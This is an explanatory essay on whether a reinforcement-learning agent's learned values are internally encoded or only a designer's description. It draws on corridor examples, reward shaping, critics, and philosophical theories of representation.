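# Whether the values a reinforcement-learning agent learns are its own or only the designer's abstraction

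## What a value function is and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error what to do. The program, called an agent, acts on its surroundings, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in the long run. Engineers have applied the method to backgammon, Go, robots and energy storage, and researchers use the same framework to model how humans and other animals choose actions.

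Almost all reinforcement-learning methods estimate how much reward lies ahead of the agent in each situation it can get into. Researchers call this quantity value, and they say that an agent has learned the value of a board position or a place in a maze. This may mean that the trained agent contains something that represents value and uses it to choose actions, or only that its designers can calculate, from outside the agent, a number that is true of it.

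### States, returns and values

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, sets out the formal problem. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning its situation insofar as it affects what happens next, and it picks an action. The environment responds with a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The probability of each reward and new state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

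The quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ nears 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. In one of the textbook's exercises, a robot gets 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement because every escape earns the same total, however long it takes.

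The value of a state is the return to expect from it:

V(s) = expected return, starting in state s and following the policy from there on.

A companion quantity attaches to actions:

Q(s, a) = expected return, starting in s, taking action a, and following the policy afterwards.

"Expected" means an average weighted by probability, since both the policy and the environment may involve chance. V(s) is the average of the Q(s, a) values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action a.

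The values of neighbouring states constrain one another. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step onward, and so

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that comes next, r is the reward on the way there, and E is the expectation over the policy's choices and the environment's responses. This is the Bellman equation. There is one such equation for every state, and only one set of numbers satisfies them all. Anyone who knows the policy and the environment can therefore solve for V on paper, without running the agent at all.

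### A corridor with four cells

An agent moves left or right along a row of four cells, A, B, C and G. A step left from A leaves it in A. Entering G earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The policy is to always move right. From C, the next step earns 1 and ends the episode, so V(C) = 1. From B, the agent earns 0 and lands in C, so V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From A, it earns 0 and lands in B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. G has a value of 0 because no reward comes after it.

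The action values are calculated the same way. Q(B, right) is 0.9, while Q(B, left), the value of stepping back to A and then going right all the way, is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An agent that had both numbers could compare them and go right, but an agent that had only the rule "go right" would take the same step.

The values depend on the policy as well as the corridor. An agent that flips a coin at every step eventually reaches G, but it takes longer, so the three Bellman equations give it lower values everywhere. An object that sits still never receives any reward.

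| Policy | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Coin flip, left or right | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reward and value differ even in this small world. The step from A to B gives no reward, yet V(B) is higher than V(A). Sutton and Barto give a richer example, a five-by-five grid on which the agent moves at random, with γ again at 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a spot from which it is likely to hit the edge. Another gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because the square it leads to has a positive value.

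A person's values, in the everyday sense, are closer to the reward than to V. A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it leads to something else. In the corridor, only entering G is terminal. Being in C is good only as a means, and its value of 1 reflects what it leads to.

### Three things that go by the name of value

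The number 0.81 can arise in the corridor in more than one way. One is as the true value, which is the expected return and exists for any policy, whether or not anything stores it. A brick lying in cell B has a policy in the formal sense, since it does the same thing in every state, and its true value there is 0. If every step spent in B earned 1, the brick's true value in B would be 10, even though the brick itself would be unchanged. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post on what makes behaviour goal-directed, repeats the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's examples of policies with no evident goal, including a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Each of these has a definite value function for any reward, so the existence of a value function is no evidence that an agent has learned anything.

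A value estimate, by contrast, is a number that some part of a system stores or computes and that is meant to match the true value. The literature distinguishes the two by notation. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) uses a small v for the true function and a capital V for the agent's estimate. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) writes the estimate as V̂ and stresses that only someone who knows the environment can calculate the true value.

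In the corridor, the estimate might be a table with one entry each for A, B and C, all starting at 0. In temporal-difference learning, one of the main ways to learn such a table, the agent moves the entry for the state it has just left toward the reward it received plus γ times the entry for the state where it arrived. Suppose each correction moves the entry all the way to that sum. On the first run to the right, the entries for A and B stay at 0, because the reward and the next state's entry are both 0, while the entry for C becomes 1. The second run raises B to 0.9, and the third raises A to 0.81. After two runs, the table is therefore wrong about A, because its entry is still 0 and the true value was 0.81 from the start.

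Another method waits until the episode is over. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, an explanatory article, describes this Monte Carlo method as a running average of the returns that followed each state:

V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + (1/n) [return − V̂(s)],

where n counts the returns averaged so far. These averages converge on the true value as the number of visits grows without limit. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network takes over, and many designs make it a separate part, the critic, alongside the part that picks actions. The critic is distinct from the reward function too. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post on how to choose rewards, points out that an agent of this kind generally judges its plans by consulting the critic, and that training pulls the critic into line with the reward only approximately, so that the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. The corridor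 has a crude version of the same gap. If an engineer removes the reward at G overnight, the true value of every cell is 0 by morning, and the table still holds 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

The remaining case is a network without a critic. Some methods adjust the policy directly, strengthening whatever actions came before high returns, and the network outputs only a choice of action. It may still have learned to compute something like value in order to make that choice. This wouldn't help in the corridor, where the agent can go right without knowing how far away G is, but it might help in a maze with several exits and some traps. Whether real networks do this is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle. In the corridor, under the always-right policy, value depends only on the distance to G, so an internal activation that tracks "two steps to go" carries the same information as one that tracks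 a value of 0.9. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the reward, because doubling it doubles the values but doesn't change the distances.

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* assumes that the agent has an estimate of value at every step "(explicitly or implicitly)", and defines an agent as a policy together with a value estimator. This is convenient for a formal theory, but it stipulates that the agent has a value estimate, which one would otherwise have to find out by examining the network.

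### The round ball

A value may be true of a trained agent without being represented inside it. The agent that always walks right has an expected return of 0.81 in cell A, whether or not anything in the agent computes or stores that number. Similarly, a ball rolls because it is round, though nothing in the ball measures or records its shape, and the word "round" comes from the people who observe it.

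The comparison can support two different conclusions. One is that the property is real but the object does not encode it. A system encodes a quantity only if it has an internal state that carries information about the quantity, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. An ordinary ball has no such state for its shape. A ball fitted with a pressure gauge, and with a pump that adds air whenever the reading drops, has one at least for its pressure. The gauge might stick, and the pump would then respond to a false reading. A critic is related to the true value roughly as the gauge is related to the pressure.

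On the other reading, the property depends on whoever applies the label, so without a labeller the object would have nothing to encode. Shape is a poor example of such a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, which deals with value in the ethical sense, uses a tennis ball to draw the contrast. The ball looks spherical because it roughly is a sphere, and shapes can be defined without mentioning anybody's responses to them. It looks yellow partly because of how human vision works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities in Early Modern Philosophy* (2022) describes an older form of this division, in which shape, size and motion are primary qualities, which are roughly the objective ones, and colour is a secondary quality. Colour is therefore a better comparison than shape for someone who thinks that value depends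 on the designer.

Each reading gets something right about value functions. V(A) has a definite value only once the policy, the corridor, the reward and γ are fixed, and arithmetic then gives 0.81. With γ = 0.5, V(A) is 0.25. With the original γ but a reward of 1 for every step to the right, instead of 1 for reaching G, V(A) is 2.71, V(B) is 1.9 and V(C) is 1, so A moves from the lowest rank to the highest. The agent takes the same steps in every case. True value is therefore objective, but only relative to a choice of reward and discount, and the agent's steps don't determine that choice.

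Even the line between agent and environment depends partly on who draws it. Sutton and Barto place anything the agent cannot change at will outside it, so they count rewards as external even when the agent's own body computes them. They add that the line can be drawn in different places for different purposes. In an exercise on driving, they ask whether the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer.

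The labeller doesn't have to be the designer either. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* argues that whether something is "really" an agent depends on how well an agent-shaped model describes it, not on the abstractions its programmers had in mind. A value function that an engineer wrote into a program may explain little of what the program does, and it may be accurate to describe a program in terms of value even if its author never thought of it that way.

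### Encoding and ownership

Whether learned values are the agent's own is really two questions. The first is whether the trained agent has an internal state that tracks expected return, that the agent uses because it tracks expected return, and that can be mistaken. Philosophers disagree about what a state must do to count as a representation, and some of the dispute over agents is that older dispute. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) asks the corresponding question about people, which is where values are located in thought. She argues that the straightforward answer is incomplete. On that answer, people or their brains decide using explicit representations of value, perhaps of both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes.

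The other question is whether, if the agent does encode value, the standard that makes its estimates right or wrong is its own. In the corridor, the entry of 0.81 is in the agent's table, but it is correct only because an engineer programmed entering G to earn 1. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe maximizing reward as the agent's goal, but within a page they tell the designer that the reward signal is "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a formal study of when rewards can express goals, notes that in practice the relevant preferences often originate with a designer, who may observe more than the learning agent does. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) instead has the reward function represent the agent's preferences. These are conventions for writing down a problem, and choosing one provides no evidence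 about whose standard it is. That depends on where the reward comes from and what the agent can do about it.

The two questions can have different answers. A critic may encode expected return precisely even though the standard comes entirely from someone else. A bacterium that swims toward sugar may have no estimate of future sugar, but it arguably has a standard that no designer gave it, which is staying alive.

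There are three competing views. The first is that value is the designer's description, which is true of the agent in terms its builders chose but need not correspond to anything inside it. The second is that the agent encodes value, because training, at least in some designs, leaves it with an internal state that tracks expected return and steers its behaviour. The third is that goals are patterns in behaviour, so an agent has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour well. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a forum essay, leans toward the third view. To explain the sense in which a value-learning agent's values are real, it compares them to an invented object on a television screen, which is "a thing" to exactly the extent that it allows a compact description of the images. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They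 examine attempts to estimate goals from behaviour and to find them in a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

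## The view that value is the designer's description

An agent can do well by a standard it does not contain. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) count as an agent any physical object that an observer chooses to view in terms of what it perceives and does. They score the agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the world, and they place this function outside both the agent and its environment. The function defines the problem the designer must solve. They add that some agents may contain a copy of the function, though an agent does not need one.

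Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads the addresses on envelopes and drops each envelope into a bin. The designer wants accurate sorting, few rejected envelopes and no jams, and chooses from a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and an expected quality. For tasks with a fixed deadline, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is a single procedure, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. The designer needs the utility function to pick that procedure, but the machine can then run it without comparing utilities.

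On this view, the values in reinforcement learning are like the utility function of the sorting machine. They describe the agent accurately and are useful to the people who build it, but the agent does not need them.

### What the describer chooses

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) labels the value function with π for the policy and M for the problem, which includes the reward function and the discount. Only π describes what the agent does, so V(A) in the corridor could be 0.81, 0.25 or 2.71 for the same steps. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count reward as external to the agent because its computation defines the task.

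This is a sound argument about true value, but it doesn't show that agents fail to encode value. A car's speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, since a parked car is at rest relative to the road but moves at about 30 kilometres per second relative to the sun. A speedometer still registers speed, and it does so relative to the road because its maker connected it to the wheels.

A table of value estimates can depend on a discount and a reward in the same way. In temporal-difference learning, the discount γ is a number in the update rule, so it affects the learned values. In the corridor's finished table, the entry for B is 0.9 times the entry for C, and the entry for A is 0.9 times the entry for B. With a γ of 0.5, the true values of A, B and C would be 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but those aren't the numbers in the table. The designer chose 0.9, and a stranger could work out that choice from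 the entries alone.

### Where the agent ends

The line between agent and environment is harder to deal with, because nothing in the agent may determine where to draw it. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts with a program that learns to play a video game from the screen image. Designers commonly shrink the image before it reaches the neural network. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent's state is the small image, or as part of the agent, so that its state is the full image. The program runs identically either way. The optimal value function, Q*, gives the expected return from taking an action and then playing as well as possible. It will generally depend on where the line is drawn, because two situations that differ in the full image may look the same in the small one.

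Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations, s_A and s_B. Only one action is available. It earns 1 in s_A and 0 in s_B, and the episode then ends, so the value of each situation is its expected reward. The system stores an estimate of 0.5 for both. If the boundary makes the situations two distinct states, their true values are 1 and 0, and both estimates are off by 0.5. If the boundary makes them one state, that state earns 1 half of the time, so its true value is 0.5 and the estimate is correct. The learning algorithm uses the same data and arithmetic in both cases.

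To encode a quantity, an agent needs an internal state that can misrepresent it. But whether a value of 0.5 is wrong has no answer until someone specifies where the agent ends and its environment begins.

The best policy can also change with the boundary. Jiang takes a task whose only reward comes at the end and is 1 with a probability p that depends on the agent's earlier actions. Jiang then replaces this random reward with two states, in each of which a different action earns the 1. A learner that can't tell the two states apart is effectively still doing the original task, and should act early on to raise p. A player that can tell them apart earns 1 every time, whatever it did earlier. Jiang concludes that demonstrations by the better-informed player may be useless to the learner. In the extreme case, the state includes the computer's random-number generator. Nothing after the start is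 then left to chance, and Q* becomes the value function of a player who knows every random outcome in advance.

Sutton and Barto's rule for drawing the line doesn't resolve these cases, because it puts the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, and Jiang's examples depend on what the agent can distinguish. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a more general conclusion. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings depending on the activity. They argue that every condition in a standard definition of agency (having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal and adapting to inputs) depends on a frame of reference whose choice is arbitrary. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition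 of a frame to later work. "Arbitrary" may be too strong, since they also suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which would make some frames better than others.

Jiang points out that the expected return of a fixed policy from the start of an episode is the same under every boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the agent many times and averaging the returns, without mentioning states. In the small example it is 0.5 either way. The boundary affects only how that total divides among situations. Those values change only when one boundary keeps information that another throws away, so processing that merely relabels the states has no effect on them.

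For someone examining a particular system, this suggests putting the boundary where the stored number gets its information. If nothing that reaches the table distinguishes s_A from s_B, then 0.5 is the best estimate the table could hold, and it is unfair to count it as two errors. If distinguishing information does reach the table and the system still outputs 0.5 for both, the estimate is wrong. Which case applies depends on how the system works, not on the describer's taste. The rule leaves some room for judgement in a deep network, where information may disappear gradually over many layers, but it makes the dependence on the boundary much less damaging than it first appears. Jiang also doesn't recommend giving up value functions. He proves performance guarantees that hold under any boundary, then says that researchers needn't always insist on guarantees of that kind.

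### Same behaviour, different values

A second argument for the designer's view comes from reward shaping, a technique for speeding up learning. When the reward for a task is rare, engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, but this can go wrong. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 for every step and gains 100 at the goal, with no discounting. If an engineer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for cycling toward a goal but didn't penalize it for cycling away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

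Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. The engineer assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential is like height on a hillside. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it again on the way down, so going in circles gives it no net reward.

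To see why the best policy survives, add up the extra rewards along any path that starts in s₀, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and the same thing happens all the way along. If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every return from a state therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does after leaving it:

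V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state keeps the actions in the same order. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, no other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, is guaranteed to keep the same policy best.

In the corridor, let each cell's potential Φ equal its value under the always-right policy, so Φ is 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B, 1 in C and 0 in G. A step left from B used to earn 0 and now earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. A step right from B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the step from C into G earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

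| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| A, left | 0 | −0.081 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| B, right | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, left | 0 | −0.171 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| C, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, left | 0 | −0.19 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

Going right is still best everywhere, and in B it is still better than going left by 0.171. But the value of every cell under the best policy is now 0. For the coin-flipping agent, the cell values fell from 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74 to −0.38, −0.38 and −0.26.

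*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, calls the disappearance of the value function remarkable, and Klassen remarks that it would make learning easy. As the table shows, every mistake is now penalized immediately, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would move right from every cell. All the foresight is in the reward function, and whoever wrote that function had to know the values beforehand. This supports the designer's view, since the agent behaves as if it cared about a distant goal although someone else did all the looking ahead.

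Potentials can also reverse the order of the values. Setting them to −2.19, −1.1 and 0 for A, B and C gives the three cells values of 3, 2 and 1, and the best policy is still to go right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents that keep some randomness in their choices. For any such policy, any assignment of numbers to states is its value function under some reward. So someone who watches an agent walk right can't tell whether A has a value of 0.81, 0 or 3.

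Behaviour alone may not determine which values an agent has, because two agents can behave alike and still store different things. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes such a pair. Both agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning moves the relevant entry toward the reward plus the discount factor γ times the best entry for the next state. One agent receives the shaped rewards, while the other receives the original rewards but starts with the potential of each state added to its entries.

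In the corridor, let the learner with shaped rewards start with 0 in all six entries, and let the other learner start with 0.81 in both entries for A, 0.9 in both for B and 1 in both for C. Suppose that each takes a step left from B, and that each correction moves the entry the whole way to its new estimate. The entry for that step falls from 0 to −0.171 in one table and from 0.9 to 0.729 in the other, a drop of 0.171 in both. Wiewiora proves that, given the same experiences, the two tables always change by the same amounts. The two learners also choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on the differences between the entries for a state, as they do in nearly all the usual methods.

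These learners can't be told apart by their behaviour, but the entries for B in their memory differ by 0.9. Shaping therefore shows that behaviour doesn't determine the values of states, but it doesn't show that the agent stores no values.

This argument still leaves the designer's view some support. The agent's choices depend on the gap of 0.171 between going right and going left, which is the same in both tables after learning, and never on the 0.9 that separates the tables. It is therefore safer to say that such an agent encodes how much better one action is than another, rather than what a state is worth. Even the size of the gap is partly a matter of convention, since doubling every reward would double it.

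### Selection by reward

Another argument for the view comes from Ringer (2022), whose forum essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes reward as a way of selecting a model's parameters. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, a training program runs the model for a number of episodes, records its actions, scores them with the reward function, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring actions more likely. The model itself never receives the score. Ringer therefore rejects the common comparison to training a dog, which likes biscuits and learns to sit in order to get more of them. The essay instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the others. After enough generations there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit.

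Suppose an agent in the corridor consists of three numbers, the probabilities of going right in A, B and C. The training program raises them after successful runs until they are close to 1. If an engineer then deletes the reward function, the agent walks right exactly as before. The designer can say that the agent's expected return in A was 0.81, but no part of the agent ever held that number or received the reward used to calculate it.

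Ringer's example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. This is less puzzling if reward merely selects among possible programs than if training made the agent want the coin, because "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same score in training. A commenter on the essay objected that the biscuit story explains the result equally well. If a dog gets biscuits for putting its paw on the answer to a sum, and the answer is always 6, the dog learns to put its paw on 6. The objection seems right, because CoinRun shows that the rewards didn't determine what the agent would learn, and that can happen whether or not the learner receives them.

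The essay largely restates Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent need not aim at reward. Another forum post, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, points out that people in the field are themselves agents whose goal is to build a system that maximizes a reward function. This fits well with the view that value is the designer's description, because it makes reward and value part of the researchers' project instead of the agent's.

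The main reply in the comments on Ringer's essay was that the argument covers only the simplest methods. Many popular methods add a critic, which the training program fits directly to the rewards. The corridor's table of estimates works this way, since the first reward at G went straight into the entry for C. In Q-learning, the agent also uses the table learned from reward to choose its actions. Some part of these agents does take in reward and keeps an estimate of how much more is coming.

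Ringer answered that a critic doesn't change the situation of the network that picks the actions. That network still receives observations and outputs actions, and the training program uses the critic only afterwards, to calculate the update. This is a fair description of many designs that keep the two parts separate, and it means that a critic can encode value without the agent consulting it when it acts. But Ringer was less sure about systems that plan. MuZero is a game-playing program that searches through possible moves, and Ringer said that its search does "want" plans that score highly according to the system's value function, as opposed to plans that get high reward. This denies that the system pursues reward, but it concedes a great deal on whether agents encode value, because it grants that the system has a value estimate and chooses by it.

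Other commenters questioned whether the model can be cleanly separated from the reward. One pointed out that engineers often let the critic and the action-picking network share some parameters, so what the critic learns from reward also changes how the agent acts. Another said that the answer depends on what "the model" includes. A policy together with its learning algorithm receives the reward, but the policy alone never does. Jiang's difficulty also applies here, since whether the agent gets reward depends on what one counts as part of the agent.

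Even where Ringer's description is accurate, it explains how the parameters came about, which doesn't determine what they compute. A breeder who selects dogs only for sitting might produce a dog that sits because it is eager to please. Likewise, a network might come to calculate its expected return without ever receiving a reward. Ringer allows something similar, saying that training can induce goal-directedness in a model that didn't have it. The selection argument undercuts the assumption that a trained agent encodes value because it has been given rewards, but it provides no evidence that the agent doesn't encode value.

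### Back to the ball

Comparing value to roundness understates, in one respect, the view that value is the designer's description, because value depends on the describer in a way that shape does not. A ball is round whatever units one measures it in and whatever one wants it for, but the value of cell A isn't settled until someone has specified a reward, a discount and a boundary.

The comparison also understates the view, because the ball's roundness helps cause its rolling, while the expected return of an agent made of three probabilities doesn't cause its next step. The rewards haven't arrived yet, and nothing inside the agent represents them. The agent moves because of its parameters, and the value describes the rewards those parameters can be expected to bring.

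However, if the view is a claim about all agents, a single trained agent would refute it if that agent had an internal quantity that tracked expected return when an experimenter varied the reward and kept the distances fixed. Changing this quantity directly would also have to change the agent's choices as a change in estimated value should. When the quantity was wrong, the agent would have to make the corresponding mistakes.

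A Q-learning table arguably meets these conditions already. In the corridor, it holds 0.9 for going right from B and 0.729 for going left. If an experimenter switches off learning and overwrites the 0.9 with 0.5, the agent moves back and forth between B and A indefinitely. If the experimenter doubles the reward at G and retrains the agent, all the entries double. A defender of the view can correctly reply that the designer put the table there and decided to call its contents values, but the agent with the altered table would turn back at B whatever its contents were called.

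The view is more plausible for networks that have no such table or critic built in. If it is right about them, researchers will be able to explain a network's choices without finding anything inside it that tracks expected return. If they do find such a quantity, and changing it alters the network's choices as predicted, the view is wrong about that network too.

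## The view that the agent encodes value itself

A Q-learning table holds numbers that its programmer chose to call values. Showing that these numbers represent value regardless of their label requires a general account of what makes an internal state represent something. Philosophers of mind have developed several such accounts, mostly for animals and brains, but their tests also apply to learning programs.

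### What a state must do to represent something

Fred Dretske's account explains representation through learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking at them is rewarded, so a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state correlates with red pellets; if the state had correlated with gravel, pecking wouldn't have been rewarded. For Dretske, this history makes the state a representation of red pellets.

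Ruth Millikan uses natural selection to explain what a signal means. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates her view with the honeybee, whose dance in the hive sends other bees to a particular place. A certain dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away, and is wrong if the nectar has gone, because nectar at that distance explains why flying there after such dances helped earlier bees survive and reproduce.

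Shea's own account combines information with function. A state F of one thing carries information about a condition G of another if P(G | F) ≠ P(G), meaning that finding the first thing in state F changes the probability of G. Information in this sense is everywhere. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. Such information becomes representation only when it explains how a system performs its function. A system's function, for Shea, is an outcome that it reaches reliably from a range of starting points, either because evolution, learning or its own survival has reinforced that outcome or because somebody designed the system to reach it.

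His example is a machine that moves along a line and stops at a charger. One internal register tracks the machine's position and another holds the charger's position. The machine subtracts one from the other and drives its wheels until the difference is zero. If noise disturbs the first register, the machine stops in the wrong place because the register misrepresents its position.

To explain what makes that place wrong, Shea imagines that an earthquake in a workshop assembles the same machine by chance. If a random event then makes it stop somewhere else, nothing determines whether it has failed or just acquired a new stopping place. But once it has recharged at the original spot a few times, and is still running because of that, stopping elsewhere is a failure.

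These accounts support the earlier definition of encoding, which required information, use and the possibility of error, and add that the use must have a function that comes from some history. A football's roundness may have a function, since a manufacturer makes it round so that it will roll, but the ball doesn't use its roundness as a sign of anything. A dent carries information about a past collision, but nothing in the ball uses that information. A dented ball has a different shape and rolls accordingly, so it isn't mistaken about its shape. Shea makes a similar point about a rifle's firing pin. The trigger moves the pin and the pin ignites the primer, and calling the pin's movement a representation would add nothing to the explanation.

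The accounts disagree about where a function can come from, which matters a good deal for computer programs. Dretske requires learning, and Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why evolution or design wouldn't be enough. Shea accepts design, but points out that a designed function depends on what the designer intended, and that a database may represent whatever its programmer intends it to. A defender of the designer's view could say the same about a Q-table. Answering this requires showing that learning gives the table's entries a function that doesn't depend on the programmer's label.

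Evidence that an agent encodes value itself has to come from how that particular learner works. Training by reward isn't enough to show it, because, as Shea notes, an outcome can reinforce an animal's behaviour even if the animal can't represent the outcome.

### One correction to one estimate

Suppose that the corridor agent keeps a table of state values, which currently holds 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The agent steps right from B to C and earns 0. Temporal-difference learning compares the old entry for B with the reward plus the discounted entry for C:

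error = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4

In practice the learning rule moves the entry only part of the way, by a fraction called the step size. With a step size of 0.1,

new V(B) = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54.

Every later step from B to C closes another tenth of the remaining gap. After twenty such steps the entry is about 0.85, approaching the true value of 0.9.

The entry of 0.5 was wrong, and the rule moved it toward the correct value. The entry also comes to carry information about the expected return, because it would end up near 1.8 if the reward at G were 2. The entry can guide action too. Suppose the agent knows where each step leads and the entry for A is 0.52. From A, a step left leaves the agent in A and a step right takes it to B. The agent prefers to stay in A while the entry for B is 0.5, but goes right once that entry rises to 0.54.

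The error signal does not reliably show whether an estimate is wrong. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* attributes a positive error to low expectations or good luck. If a state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the episode then ends, its true value is 0.5. A correct entry of 0.5 still produces an error of +0.5 or −0.5 on every visit. Wrong entries can also produce no error, as when the corridor's table holds 0.18 for B and 0.2 for C. The step between them then produces an error of zero, though both entries are far too low. The agent can check its estimates only against rewards and one another, but an estimate is right only if it matches the true value.

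Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) agree in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that value estimates are representations, but they think that such representations stand in for the outcomes of actions and succeed by bringing in reward, whether or not they are accurate. A table with 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.7 for C has every value wrong, yet an agent that uses it goes right from every cell and collects all the available reward. If reward were the only standard, this table would be as good as the correct one, but temporal-difference learning would still change its entries to the correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The learning rule corrects the entries even when the agent's behaviour is already faultless, which is a reason to think that they are about expected return and do more than rank the cells.

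The entries might still represent something that correlates with expected return, such as nearness to an exit. Shea's rough test is that strengthening the correlation that gives a state its content should make the system better at its task. Suppose the corridor had a second exit, just to the left of A, with a reward of 0.1. If the entries tracked nearness to an exit more closely, an agent in A would leave by the second exit and miss the larger reward. If they tracked expected return more closely, it would go right. By this test, the entries represent expected return.

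### Four designs

The corridor's table is an easy case because it lists the value estimates explicitly and the agent uses them to act. Other designs store the estimates elsewhere or don't use them after training.

In Q-learning, estimating and choosing are nearly the same operation. Butlin describes DQN, a program from 2015 that reached human level on Atari video games with a neural network in place of a table. The program receives the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. Its network estimates how many points are still to come after each possible action, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. Training passes credit for points back to earlier moves, as in the corridor's table. The network encodes value by construction. Training corrects its estimates when they are wrong, and those estimates determine what the program does.

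A planner instead uses value estimates to score the futures it imagines when choosing a plan. In the forum essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes such an agent, which learns a model of the world and, as a separate data structure, a value function. It can't score a plan with the real reward function, because it learns about reward only by receiving it. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero works roughly this way. It searches possible continuations and, unless a line of play reaches the end of the game, relies on a learned estimate of how good the resulting position is.

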